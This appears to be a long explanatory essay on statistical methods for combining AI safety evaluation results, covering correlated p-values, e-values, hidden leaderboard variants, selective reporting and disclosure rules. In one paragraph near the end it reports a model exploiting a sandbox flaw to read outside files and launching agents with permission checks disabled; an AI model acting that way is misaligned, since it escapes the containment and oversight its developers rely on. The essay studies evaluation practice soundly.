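Fisher's test is affected slightly less, with a false positive rate of about 13% for ten results and a correlation of 0.2. For both tests, the error grows with the number of results, as it does under selective reporting. But Stouffer's false positive rate approaches 50% here rather than 100%, because shared luck is as likely to hurt the new model as to help it.

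### Adjusting Fisher's and Stouffer's tests

If the correlations are known, the adjustment to Stouffer's test is simple. The analyst divides the sum of the z-scores by its true standard deviation:

Z = (z₁ + … + zₖ) / √(k + 2 × the sum of the correlations over all pairs).

Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022), in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium*, call this Strube's method. They also describe Brown's method, which does the same for Fisher's test. Correlation leaves the mean of Fisher's statistic X at 2k but changes its variance to

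V = 4k + 2 × the sum of the covariances over all pairs,

where each covariance is between two terms of the form −2 ln p. For one-sided p-values whose z-scores have correlation ρ, Zhang and Wu (2020), in *Accurate p-Value Calculation for Generalized Fisher's Combination Tests Under Dependence*, give an approximation by Kost and McDermott:

covariance ≈ 3.263ρ + 0.710ρ² + 0.027ρ³.

The sum X no longer has a chi-squared distribution, so Brown approximates its distribution with a scaled chi-squared that has the same mean and variance. The analyst divides X by c = V/(4k) and compares the result with a chi-squared distribution with f = 8k²/V degrees of freedom. For ten results with a correlation of 0.2, V is about 101, c is 2.53 and f is 7.9. The 5% threshold for X rises from 31.4 to about 38.9.

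In the running example, if the developer withheld nothing, the adjusted p-values would be as follows.

| Correlation between the five results | Fisher with Brown's adjustment | Stouffer with Strube's adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 in a million | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.00005 |
| 0.5 | 0.0017 | 0.0013 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

At a correlation of 1, the five evaluations are one evaluation repeated, and both methods correctly return its p-value. Weaker findings lose joint significance at lower correlations. The p-values 0.04, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.30 stop being jointly significant at a correlation of about 0.12 with Fisher's test and 0.26 with Stouffer's.

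Cinar and Viechtbauer tested the adjustments on 30,910 human genes, using simulated traits unrelated to the genes. The unadjusted Fisher and Stouffer tests rejected too often, sometimes far too often. The false positive rate averaged 5% for Brown's method and slightly more for Strube's. Zhang and Wu found that Brown's method gives too many false positives at significance levels stricter than 5%, so an adjusted p-value of 0.0001 may be too small.

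Strube's and Brown's methods both assume that the z-scores are jointly normal and that the analyst knows how they are correlated. Strube's needs only the average correlation, while Brown's needs the correlation for each pair. An analyst who has the score on every prompt can estimate the part of the correlation that comes from shared prompts or a shared baseline. Estimating the part that comes from random variation between training runs requires more than one trained model.

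A reader who knows nothing about the correlations can divide the sum of the z-scores by k instead of √k. The test remains valid if the z-scores are jointly normal, because the standard deviation of their sum cannot exceed k. This gives a p-value of 0.01 in the running example. Like the two adjustments, however, this method does not account for unreported results.

### E-values

E-values, an alternative to p-values, can handle dependence and missing results together. An e-value is a nonnegative number whose average under the null hypothesis is at most 1. Vovk and Wang (2019), in *E-values*, explain it as the result of a bet against the null. A reader stakes one dollar on terms that make no profit on average if the null is true, and the e-value is the amount returned. A large return is evidence against the null. Under the null, an e-value reaches 20 or more at most 5% of the time, because otherwise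 those cases alone would push the average above 1, so rejecting the null at 20 or more is a valid test at the 5% level.

The reader can convert a p-value into an e-value with any decreasing function whose average over p-values from 0 to 1 is at most 1. One such function is 1/(2√p), which turns 0.01 into 5 and 0.0001 into 50. The reader has to choose the function before seeing the results.

A reader can combine e-values by averaging them. The expected value of an average equals the average of the expected values, however strongly the quantities depend on each other, so the average of several e-values is also an e-value.

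A reader who knows N, the total number of evaluations, can include missing results by counting each unreported e-value as zero and dividing the sum of the reported ones by N. As with the Fisher bound for a known N, leaving results out can only lower the score, so the false positive rate is at most 5% under any reporting rule. Unlike that bound, the average does not require independent tests. The conditions on N are the same for both.

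This approach greatly reduces power. In the running example, each p-value of 0.01 becomes an e-value of 5, so the average is 5 even if the developer hid nothing, well short of the 20 needed for significance. With this conversion, five equal p-values are jointly significant only if each is about 0.0006 or lower. Five p-values of 0.0001 would remain significant with up to seven unreported results.

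A reader could do better with a bet that returns 100 if p is at most 0.01 and nothing otherwise. The five published results return 500 in total, so the average over N results is at least 20 for N up to 25, and the finding withstands 20 unreported results. (Rüger's rule, which multiplies the fifth-smallest of N p-values by N/5, gives the same answer.) But this number depends heavily on the cutoff. At 0.05 the finding withstands no unreported results, and at 0.009 all five e-values are zero. Choosing 0.01 because the published p-values are 0.01 would make the test invalid.

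Better e-values reduce the loss of power but do not remove it. Suppose a developer publishes five independent evaluations, each with 50% power to detect an improvement. Stouffer's test detects the improvement 98% of the time. Averaging e-values detects it only about 18% of the time, even if each e-value is a likelihood ratio set to the true size of the improvement. Vovk and Wang prove that no method that treats all the e-values alike does usefully better than averaging without assuming something about how the e-values depend on each other.

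Independent e-values can be multiplied instead, which is much more powerful. Five e-values of 5 have a product of 3,125. But counting even one hidden result as zero would make the product zero, so multiplication does not protect against selective reporting.

### When correlation helps

Correlation makes a false positive more likely when results are combined, but less likely when a developer publishes only the best of several attempts. Suppose a developer tries five variants of a model, none of them safer than the old one, and publishes a single test of the variant that did best. If the five variants are nearly identical, their scores will be too, so picking the best barely raises the chance of a false positive. The table compares this with combining five published results.

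| Correlation | Best of five published alone | All five published and combined with Stouffer's test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23% | 5% |
| 0.2 | 21% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 17% | 17% |
| 1 | 5% | 23% |

Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, study the first of these situations. They consider a company that privately scores N variants of a model and submits the best to a public leaderboard, where a competitor is also listed. Outsiders see the two published scores but not those of the other variants. The null hypothesis is that none of the N variants is truly better than the competitor.

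Each variant's score has three random parts. The first, question difficulty, affects every model and cancels when one score is subtracted from another. The second is a family part that affects all the company's variants, and the third is luck specific to one variant. Selection acts mainly on the third. The false positive rate is highest when every variant is exactly as good as the competitor, so Yang and Chen calculate their p-values for that case.

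Let ρ_w be the correlation between the scores of two variants, and ρ_b the correlation between a variant and the competitor. The leads of any two variants over the competitor then have a correlation of

r = 1 − (1 − ρ_w) / (2(1 − ρ_b)).

For a given amount of shared luck H, the N leads are independent, so the chance that at least one of them exceeds z is

1 − Φ((z − √r × H) / √(1 − r))ᴺ.

Averaging this over H, which has a standard normal distribution, gives the p-value for a published lead of z standard errors.

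Outsiders know neither N nor ρ_w. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden variants a published lead can withstand, an approach similar to Rosenthal's fail-safe number. The result is a curve that gives this number for each assumed correlation. They use the lowest correlation between any two variants because an average can be misleading. If a family consists of near-copies and one very different variant, its average correlation is high, but the different variant still gives the company another chance at a lucky score.

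Their main example uses N = 27, the number of variants that Meta tested privately before releasing Llama 4. Assuming ρ_b = 0.5, the first two columns of results below show the z-score that a lead would need with 27 variants, and the number of independent variants that would require the same z-score. The last two columns apply the curve to the top model's lead of 2.61 standard errors on an older version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models.

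| Lowest correlation between variants | z-score needed with 27 variants | Equivalent independent variants | Variants the top model's lead withstands | The same, allowing for errors in the estimated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 2.77 | 18.5 | 13 | 7 |
| 0.56 | 2.68 | 14.0 | 17 | 8 |
| 0.71 | 2.54 | 9.2 | 30 | 11 |
| 0.86 | 2.31 | 4.8 | 165 | 30 |

The 27 correlated variants have the same effect as 5 to 19 independent ones. The significance threshold is a z-score of 1.645 for a single test and 2.90 with the Bonferroni correction for 27 tests. Under Bonferroni, the top model's lead stays significant with up to 11 variants, whatever their correlation. After the allowance for estimated inputs, the curve permits more than 11 only if the variants are very similar. The lead stays significant with 27 variants only if their correlation is at least 0.85.

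### Which correlation to use

The right correlation to use depends on how the benchmark scores are combined. Yang and Chen trained five variants of a small Qwen model and tested them on MMLU, which has 14,042 general-knowledge questions, and GSM8K, which has 1,319 school maths problems. With all the questions pooled, the typical correlation between two variants was 0.90. But the leaderboard ranks models by an average that gives each benchmark equal weight, and for that score the correlation was only 0.46.

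The difference arises because a short benchmark has a larger sampling error. GSM8K had under 9% of the questions but contributed 91% of the variance in the average score, and the correlation between variants was only 0.40 on it. MMLU, where the correlation was 0.94, contributed the other 9%. Someone who used the pooled figure would badly underestimate how much the company could gain by picking the best variant.

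The correlation of 0.46 comes from treating the individual questions as a random sample. When Yang and Chen instead treated MMLU's 57 subjects as the random sample, the correlation rose to 0.92, because the variants do well and badly on the same subjects. For a safety score that averages several sets of prompts, the correlation likewise depends on how much each set contributes to the error and whether the prompts or the topics are treated as the sample.

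None of this matters for most leaderboard claims. Yang and Chen checked 394 claims that one company's model is better than the next-ranked model from another company. In 391 of them, the lead was too small to be significant even with no hidden variants. The median lead was 0.17 standard errors. With 27 variants and a correlation of 0.56, two of the other three claims were no longer significant. The third fell outside the range where the statistical model applies, though it passed the Bonferroni correction. On a newer version of the leaderboard, one lead of 3.01 standard errors remained significant after every adjustment in the main analysis.

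Yang and Chen do not claim that any of these companies hid variants, and their curve cannot estimate how many were hidden. Its guarantee also requires that the company fixed its set of variants before seeing any scores, so it no longer holds if the company used the scores to decide which variant to train next. Yang and Chen suggest that leaderboards ask companies how many candidates they had and for a record of how they chose them.

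## What AI developers report and what they leave out

Outsiders know about Meta's 27 variants only because researchers counted them. Nobody seems to have published a similar count for safety evaluations. Most of the evidence on what developers leave out comes from people who read published reports and looked for gaps, which can have several causes.

A p-value may be missing because the developer never ran the evaluation, ran it but kept the result private, or published the result with too little detail for anyone to calculate one. The file-drawer problem covers only the results kept private.

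An evaluation that nobody ran has no p-value, so it can't bias a combined test. Even if a developer avoided a subject because it expected bad news, the p-values from the evaluations it did run are still uniform under the global null, although the combined p-value doesn't cover the avoided subject. The exception is when a developer drops an evaluation after a disappointing trial run, because the trial run is itself an unpublished result.

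Leaving out detail can have the same effect as leaving results unpublished. A reader who can't calculate a p-value for a result has to exclude it from the combined test. If developers give less detail about their bad results, the reader ends up with a selected set even if the developers published every result.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The clearest evidence of hidden results comes from capability evaluations. On Chatbot Arena, a website run by LMArena, users see two anonymous answers to their prompt and vote for the better one. The site turns these votes into a score for each model, adjusted for the strength of the models it was compared with.

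*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed about two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. In early 2025 the researchers also randomly sampled contests from the site to look for unreleased models. They found that some developers tested several private variants at once and could choose which one to make public. Meta had 27 such variants on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on the image leaderboard. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, as the paper acknowledges.

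This count supplies N, which is more than readers usually have. It doesn't show how Meta chose among the variants, because Singh and colleagues could not see the private scores. They estimated the possible gain by simulation instead. In a simulated family of variants with an average score of 1200, the best of 20 scored about 50 points above the average. (A summary elsewhere in the paper puts the gain at about 100 points for only 10 variants, without describing how that simulation worked.)

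LMArena objects in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the 100-point figure depends on an arbitrary choice of how much the simulated scores vary. It estimates that the gain is about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and that it shrinks as new votes arrive.

LMArena's figure is plausible for luck alone. A score from 3,000 votes has a standard error of roughly 6 points, so the best of 50 equally good models would score about 14 points too high on average. Singh and colleagues simulated variants that also differ in true quality, so part of their larger gain comes from picking a better model. LMArena argues that helping developers find their best model is good. In a hypothesis test, a lead that reflects a better model isn't a false positive, but it becomes misleading if the developer then releases a different variant. Singh and colleagues say nothing guarantees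 that the model on the leaderboard is the one customers can use. LMArena says it publishes results only for publicly available models.

As a live experiment, Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model in March 2025. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly replies that the difference is ordinary noise, since the margins of error overlap and 17 points is only about 1.1 standard errors of the difference. But selective reporting turns this noise into higher published scores. With a standard error of about 11 points for each score, publishing the better of two identical copies adds 6 points on average, and publishing the best of 27 would add about 22.

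Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The gap is about 2.2 standard errors, so some of it probably reflects a real difference. A developer that chose the higher-scoring version would benefit from both the real difference and chance variation in the scores.

In response to the paper, LMArena said it would label a score "provisional" if the developer had tested more than 10 models in parallel, until the released model had received 2,000 new votes. A score based only on the new votes would have no selection bias, but if LMArena pools them with an equal number of old votes, half of the bias remains. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score and to cap the number of private variants, for example at three. Even if some scores stayed unpublished, a public cap would give readers an upper limit on N.

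LMArena runs the tests on Chatbot Arena, so it has a record of every submission. Developers, however, run most of their safety evaluations on their own computers, where no outsider keeps such a record.

### Gaps in published safety reports

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest survey of what developers publish. It covers 186 reports that developers released with their models and 183 later sources, most of them by outsiders. Each was scored for detail in seven areas, including bias, privacy, environmental impact and sensitive content, which is the closest of the seven to a typical safety evaluation. A source scored 0 in an area if it contained no evaluation, 1 if it mentioned one vaguely, 2 if it gave a concrete result with limited explanation, and 3 if it gave enough detail to understand the result properly.

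The developers' reports averaged 0.72 and the outside sources averaged 2.62. This comparison probably exaggerates the difference. A developer's report scored 0 for every area it didn't mention, while the survey included outside sources because they contained an evaluation. The developers' low scores are still informative by themselves. On sensitive content, Google averaged 1.8, Anthropic 1.33 and OpenAI 1.29.

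A developer scores 0 whether it never ran an evaluation or ran it and kept the results private. A score of 1 is more suggestive of unreported results, because a developer can get it by saying that it checks for a problem without giving a result. Meta's reports scored 3 on sensitive content for every model in the survey up to Llama 2, and 1 for every model from Llama 3 to Llama 4. If Meta was still running these tests, it left the results out of the later reports. But a general warning that the model may produce such content also scores 1, so the scores alone don't prove that Meta was still testing.

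Reuel and colleagues also interviewed people who work for model developers, and their answers point to both causes. One said that companies often run such evaluations only if they help to sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation, which means that some evaluations never happen. Another said of environmental impact that companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything," which describes withholding information because of what it would show. The interviews were few and anonymous, and Reuel and colleagues don't present them as representative. The interviews give a reason to expect selective reporting, but they don't measure how common it is.

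*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a checklist called STREAM. The checklist sets out what a developer should disclose about tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. All three reports came out before the checklist did. Analysts, usually two working independently, scored the evaluations against the checklist and invited the companies to challenge the scores.

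Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least in part by one or more of the three reports, and seven were met by none. The unmet criteria included stating what result would have proved the developer's conclusion wrong and whether the developer had set that condition in advance. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether the developer chose its threshold after seeing the score. All three reports included a version of the same virology test, but only Google DeepMind's gave labelled confidence intervals for it. Readers of the other two would have to work out the margins of error before they could calculate a p-value.

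The virology test also shows that a result can depend heavily on the version of a test. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the earlier model o1 both scored 59% on a version with one correct answer per question. The test's creators later ran a harder version, which requires a model to identify all the correct answers, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. A reader of OpenAI's report would have seen no increase in a worrying capability. The creators published their recommended method after OpenAI's report came out, so this wasn't selective reporting. But a developer that had both results could report only the one that suited it.

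A report could get a perfect score on STREAM even if the developer had left out some of its evaluations. Reed and colleagues applied most of the criteria to each evaluation that a report presented, and no criterion covers whether the developer ran others without reporting them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) has the same limitation. It scored 20 evaluation reports from developers and outside testers on how well they explained the context of the tests. The average was 0.86 out of 2. The lowest average, 0.15, was for information about how the evaluators were chosen and paid, which readers need to judge the evaluators' incentives.

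*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, most of which are general benchmarks and not safety tests. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, so nobody can estimate a reporting ratio for these pairs by comparing original results with repeats. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold about half the time. Selective reporting could explain some of these gaps, but so could differences in prompts and settings, and 96.5% of the results lacked at least one of the details needed to check.

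An outsider who repeats a developer's safety evaluation may also have difficulty telling whether the model is still the same. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Seven publish quantitative safety metrics and six compare successive versions, but none publishes enough information for an outsider to tell whether the model answering a request is the one in the safety report. If a repeat gives a worse result, the developer may have chosen a favorable result to report, or it may have changed the model since.

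One person scored the companies, and a second checked whether the evidence supported the scores. The analysis covers only what outsiders can observe, so it can't show how often companies change their models without disclosing it, or what the two companies without quantitative metrics have measured in private.

### Unwelcome results that developers did publish

The system cards for Claude Opus 5.5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.5 all report regressions, such as GPT-5.5's lower scores in six of nine categories. These rule out the simplest reporting rules, under which a developer publishes only significant improvements or only results that favour the new model. The cards don't give a reporting ratio, because that also depends on how many similar results each developer withheld.

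If a developer publishes the same nine categories with every model, readers will notice when one disappears, so the developer has little room to select among them. Readers can't tell whether results from new evaluations are missing, because they don't know how many the developer tried. Combining only the evaluations that also appeared in the previous card would therefore reduce the risk of selection, but a developer could still rerun a familiar evaluation until the score improved.

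### What the rules require

Rules in the European Union and California now require some disclosure, but neither set gives the public a full list of results.

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can sign to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale harm, from the most capable models. Companies that sign must send a report on each of these models to the EU's regulator, the AI Office. The report must contain "all results of model evaluations relevant to understanding the systemic risks", a description of how the company ran and scored each evaluation, and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation.

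The public gets much less information. Companies must publish a summary of the report only if this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards if published. The summary need only include "high-level descriptions" of the risk assessment's results.

California's SB 53 has a narrower requirement. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, large developers must publish "summaries" of their catastrophic risk assessments and the results when they release a new frontier model, and a system card can serve this purpose. They may redact trade secrets and information that could endanger security, but must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Summaries of assessments of models that a company uses internally go to the state's Office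 of Emergency Services instead and stay confidential, according to a California Assembly analysis of the bill.

| | What the authorities receive | What the public receives |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | All evaluation results relevant to systemic risk | A summary, where necessary, with sensitive material removed |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of risk assessments for internal use | Summaries of risk assessments and their results, with redactions |

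The EU's rule comes closest to revealing N, but only to the AI Office. The word "relevant" also leaves the company some discretion. A company might decide that an abandoned run or an early variant's score does not help in understanding the risks, although a combined test would need to count it.

California also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A summary that mentioned five good results and omitted five bad ones might break this rule. But the rule exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and an outsider would first have to discover the omission.

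### How readers could learn the number of evaluations

Developers could reveal N most directly by registering evaluations before running them. Each developer would file a dated public list of its planned evaluations, with the comparison, number of prompts and statistical test for each. Readers could then count the entries and see which ones had no published result.

If the developer in the running example had registered eight independent evaluations and published five, the Fisher bound for a known N would give a combined p-value of at most 0.0001, whatever the other three showed.

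Medicine has the longest experience with registration. Leading medical journals have required it since 2005 for any trial they publish, and US law has required many trials to post their results since 2007. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of heart disease drugs and supplements funded by one US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published later, when researchers had to declare that outcome in advance.

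Registration may not explain the whole drop, since standard treatment for heart disease also improved over those decades and left less room for new drugs to help. But there is a similar pattern in psychology, where Registered Reports have positive results far less often than ordinary articles.

AI developers could evade a registration requirement more easily than medical researchers can. Medical researchers have to recruit patients over months or years, usually at several hospitals, so running a trial secretly before registering it is impractical. An AI developer can run many automated evaluations in an afternoon, look at the scores, and register only the evaluations that went well. To prevent this, an outside body could write the prompts and keep them secret until the developer had registered. It could also run the evaluation itself and count the attempts, as LMArena can.

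A complete list of the tests run, published afterwards, would be simpler and would help nearly as much if readers could trust it. It should include abandoned runs, reruns and tests of unreleased variants, but it wouldn't need to give results, so a developer could disclose how many tests it ran without revealing dangerous details. Current reporting standards don't call for such a list. *Evaluation Cards*, for example, focuses on information likely to appear in published documents and leaves commitments made before a test to separate registration systems.

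Outside testers could also supply results that the developer hasn't selected, but only if they can publish freely. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) report in *Frontier AI Auditing* that when outsiders get access to private information, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment. The contracts for these assessments are rarely public. For testers without special access, the problem is terms of service that may discourage independent testing, which Abraham and Bucknall found at six of the nine companies. The EU Code offers some protection by letting outside evaluators decide whether to publish their findings, subject to any confidentiality obligations they have already accepted.

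Outsiders publish unfavourable results in large numbers. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026, identified 1,120 findings in 449 reports by governments, academics and evaluation organisations, and classed 211 of them as evidence of a credible safety hazard in a particular model or developer. But outsiders may also leave some results unpublished. A research group that looks for failures and finds none has less to write about, so selective reporting could make outsiders' published results overstate the danger and developers' understate it. A reader who wants to combine outside results therefore also needs to know how many evaluations the outsiders ran, including those they didn't report.

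### No estimate for safety evaluations yet

Nobody appears to have estimated a selection function for safety evaluations. Singh and colleagues studied capability, and they counted hidden variants but didn't see their scores. The surveys of safety reports measured how much detail developers gave, but none compared published results with unpublished ones, which would require access to both.

In medicine, regulators can see unpublished trials, because companies must submit their trials to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to get a drug approved. Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, used the FDA's files to trace 74 trials. Journals published 37 of the 38 trials that the FDA considered positive. Of the 36 that it considered negative or questionable, 22 were not published, 11 were published in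 a way that made them look positive, and three were published as negative.

Positive trials were therefore about 2.5 times as likely as the others to be published in some form, and about 12 times as likely to be published with a conclusion that agreed with the FDA's. The gap between these ratios shows how much a count of missing results can understate the problem when some published results were changed before publication.

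The AI Office could make a similar comparison for the companies that have signed the EU Code. It receives all the results that bear on systemic risk and can check which appear in each company's public system card. It could then publish the proportion each company made public, without disclosing any individual evaluation.

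## Do the corrections carry over to developers' evaluations?

The corrections are sound as mathematics, so whether they work on a system card depends on what a reader can find out about it. To combine a developer's published safety results, a reader has to assume that:

1. the published scores contain enough detail to calculate valid p-values;
2. the global null, that the new model is no safer on any of the evaluations, is worth rejecting;
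3. the evaluations are independent, or the reader knows how strongly they are correlated;
4. the reader knows the reporting rule, or at least a limit on it, and the developer decides separately whether to report each result;
5. if the reporting rule is unknown, the reader knows how many evaluations the developer ran.

### Turning published scores into p-values

To compare a new model with an older one, a reader needs the number of prompts and the number of failures for each model, with both models tested on the same prompts and scored by the same rule. The exact paired test also requires knowing which prompts the models disagreed on.

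Published AI research seldom includes all this. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) cites a survey of over 400 benchmark papers, only 16% of which reported any statistics. System cards vary in how much they report. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 gives the number of prompts for its tests of malicious coding, malicious computer use and election-related requests, but only a percentage and a margin for most of its harmlessness tests. That is enough for a rough p-value if the reader knows what the margin means. The card reports a margin of ±0.66 percentage points for one failure in 300 election prompts, which matches a 95% interval, so dividing a margin by 1.96 should give roughly the standard error.

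OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses the right test, an exact paired test, for eight categories of disallowed content, but it reports the results only as an asterisk beside each significant change. GPT-5.5 Instant scored lower than GPT-5.3 Instant in six of the eight categories, and two of those drops, in gore and sexual content, have asterisks.

Suppose an asterisk means a two-sided p-value below 0.05. In a one-sided test of the hypothesis that the new model is no more harmful, the p-values are then at most 0.025 for each of the two starred drops, 0.5 for each of the other four drops, and 1 for each of the two rises. Fisher's test gives a combined p-value of 0.21 at these upper limits. The true combined p-value could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.21, so we can't tell from the asterisks whether the model got worse.

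Readers can work out one of the missing counts from the scores. On extremism, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 1.000, GPT-5.2 Instant 0.981 and GPT-5.5 Instant 0.943. If each prompt got one answer, the smallest set that could produce these scores has 53 prompts, with zero, one and three failures. The next possible size is 105, but GPT-5.5 Instant would then have six failures to GPT-5.3 Instant's none, and that difference would have received an asterisk. So there were probably 53 prompts, which gives a one-sided p-value of 1/8 and lowers the upper limit on the combined p-value from 0.21 to 0.11. This works only because GPT-5.3 Instant had no failures, so the two models disagreed on exactly the prompts that GPT-5.5 Instant failed.

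The baseline can be a problem even when the counts are available. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of a claim that training cut toxic outputs by 80% compared with the untrained model. Checking this claim would require the original model and the evaluation pipeline, among other things, and developers almost never release the pipeline. Older models' scores also change between cards because developers update both the evaluations and the models, so scores are comparable only within one card.

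The choice of prompts can also favour the new model, as in the jailbreak evaluation of GPT-6 Astra. One of OpenAI's tests for factual errors in GPT-5.5 Instant has the same problem, because it uses conversations in which users had flagged earlier models' mistakes.

### Small samples, repeated runs and graders

Fable 5.1 failed one of the 300 harmful election prompts and Claude Opus 5 failed none. The usual normal approximation gives a one-sided p-value of 0.16 for the hypothesis that Fable 5.1 is no more harmful than Opus 5. The exact paired p-value is 0.5, because the models differed on only one prompt and, if they were equally harmful, either was equally likely to be the one that failed it. The approximate p-value is too low because the approximation treats Opus 5's perfect score as having no sampling error.

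Arawjo warns against another common method, the bootstrap, which estimates error by drawing repeated samples from the observed scores. The bootstrap has the same weakness here, because a sample drawn from 300 successes never contains a failure. Arawjo's software chooses a method based on the type of data and the sample size, and reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

Repeated runs can make a sample look bigger than it is. Anthropic gave each model 61 malicious coding prompts, ten times each. Fable 5.1 refused 551 of 610 (90.3%) and Opus 5 refused 510 (83.6%). The one-sided p-value for Fable 5.1's higher refusal rate is 0.0002 if all 610 answers from each model are independent, but 0.13 if each model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, because there are then only 61 independent observations per model.

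The correct p-value lies somewhere between the two, and an outsider can't tell where without the scores for each prompt. Wang found that prediction noise usually exceeds data noise, which would put the correct value closer to the smaller one. But that finding comes from other kinds of benchmark, including maths and coding, and models may be more consistent about which harmful requests they refuse.

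Wang also offers a shortcut for readers without paired data. Across more than 100,000 pairs of models, the standard error of a paired difference was usually close to √(s(1 − s)/n), the standard error of a single score s on n questions. The unpaired formula gives a figure about √2 times as large. Fable 5.1 refused 96 of 112 malicious computer-use tasks, and Opus 5 refused 105. The unpaired p-value for greater harm by Fable 5.1 is 0.023, and Wang's shortcut lowers it to 0.008. Nobody seems to have checked the shortcut on safety evaluations.

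Errors by a model-based grader are harder to account for than small samples. Arawjo found that running significance tests on the grader's raw scores produces too many false positives. For many measures of agreement, the risk is highest when the grader agrees almost perfectly with people, probably because such a grader has little random error, so even a small consistent bias becomes statistically significant.

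Arawjo recommends prediction-powered inference, which uses a small set of human labels to estimate the grader's bias and subtract it. Suppose a grader finds harmful content in 12% of 1,000 answers from the old model and 6% of 1,000 from the new one. The raw p-value for an improvement is about one in a million. People then check another 100 answers from each model and find that the grader missed harmful content in 2% of the old model's answers and 6% of the new one's. The corrected rates are 14% and 12%. The standard error of the difference rises from 1.3 to 3.0 percentage points because it now includes the uncertainty in the human checks, and the p-value rises to 0.26.

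A developer could run such a check on its own graders, but an outsider who has only the final percentages has to assume that the graders treat both models alike.

### Whether the global null is worth rejecting

Most people deciding whether to use a model would want to know whether it has become more dangerous in any way that matters. Few would be satisfied to learn only that it is safer on at least one evaluation.

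Developers' results often improve on some topics and worsen on others. Anthropic reports that, in longer conversations, Claude Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 on biological weapons but worse on surveillance and influence operations. Fisher's test gives these topics equal weight. Stouffer's test can use weights, but the usual weights reflect the number of prompts, not the severity of the harm.

One severe failure can matter more than any average. Suppose a new model halves the rate of harmful answers on nine evaluations, but on the tenth it gives usable instructions for a biological weapon once in 200 prompts, where the old model never did. The p-value for greater harm on the tenth evaluation is 0.5, so the failure has almost no effect on any combined test, and the nine improvements would make the combined p-value for greater safety tiny.

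Some of the most serious evidence has no p-value. While testing Fable 5.1, one of Anthropic's partners saw the model exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment for the test, and read files outside it. Anthropic's monitoring also found rare cases in which the model started other agents with their permission checks switched off. Anthropic rated the sandbox incident as low severity, and a combination test can't help readers judge whether that rating is right.

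The global null is more useful for testing whether a model has become more harmful. A small combined p-value then means that the model has probably got worse on at least one evaluation, which is a good reason to look further even if the test doesn't identify which one.

### Combining effect sizes instead

P-values also mix the size of a change with the number of prompts, so a fall in harmful answers from 12% to 5.5% on 200 prompts counts for about as much as one from 12% to 11.9% on a million. An effect size measures only the change. For two rates a and b, one standard measure is Cohen's h:

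h = 2 arcsin(√a) − 2 arcsin(√b).

It is 0.23 for the first fall and 0.003 for the second. By convention, an h of 0.2 is a small effect.

Ackerman, Farchi and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical multi-metric evaluation and visualization of LLM system predictive performance*, built a tool that reports both kinds of number. When several metrics cover the same questions, the tool puts them on a common scale and averages them before running any test. Only when the questions differ does it combine test results, and then it averages the effect sizes as well as combining the p-values. For the p-values it uses an adjusted form of the harmonic mean, which divides the number of p-values by the sum of their reciprocals. (They avoided Stouffer's test partly because of how it handles a p-value of 1.)

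Ackerman and colleagues tried the tool on 15 code-writing systems in four programming languages. Every pair of systems differed significantly by the combined p-values. This result doesn't show which differences are big enough to matter, and the researchers note that significant differences often have small effect sizes.

A hierarchical model assumes that the true improvement varies between evaluations around some average, and it estimates both the average and the spread. If the average improvement were 2 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 3 points between evaluations, true performance would have declined on about a quarter of such evaluations. A combined p-value doesn't estimate the average or the spread. With only a handful of evaluations, though, the hierarchical model's estimate of the spread is rough.

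The main argument for keeping p-values is that safety evaluations use different scales, so p-values may be all their results have in common. One evaluation measures refusals, another measures how often an attacker succeeds after many attempts, and a third grades answers from 1 to 10. The argument holds for some sets of evaluations, but most of the harmlessness results in the two companies' cards are shares of acceptable responses, which are easy to put on one scale. If results are too different for a common effect size to make sense, probably no one needs a single verdict on all of them.

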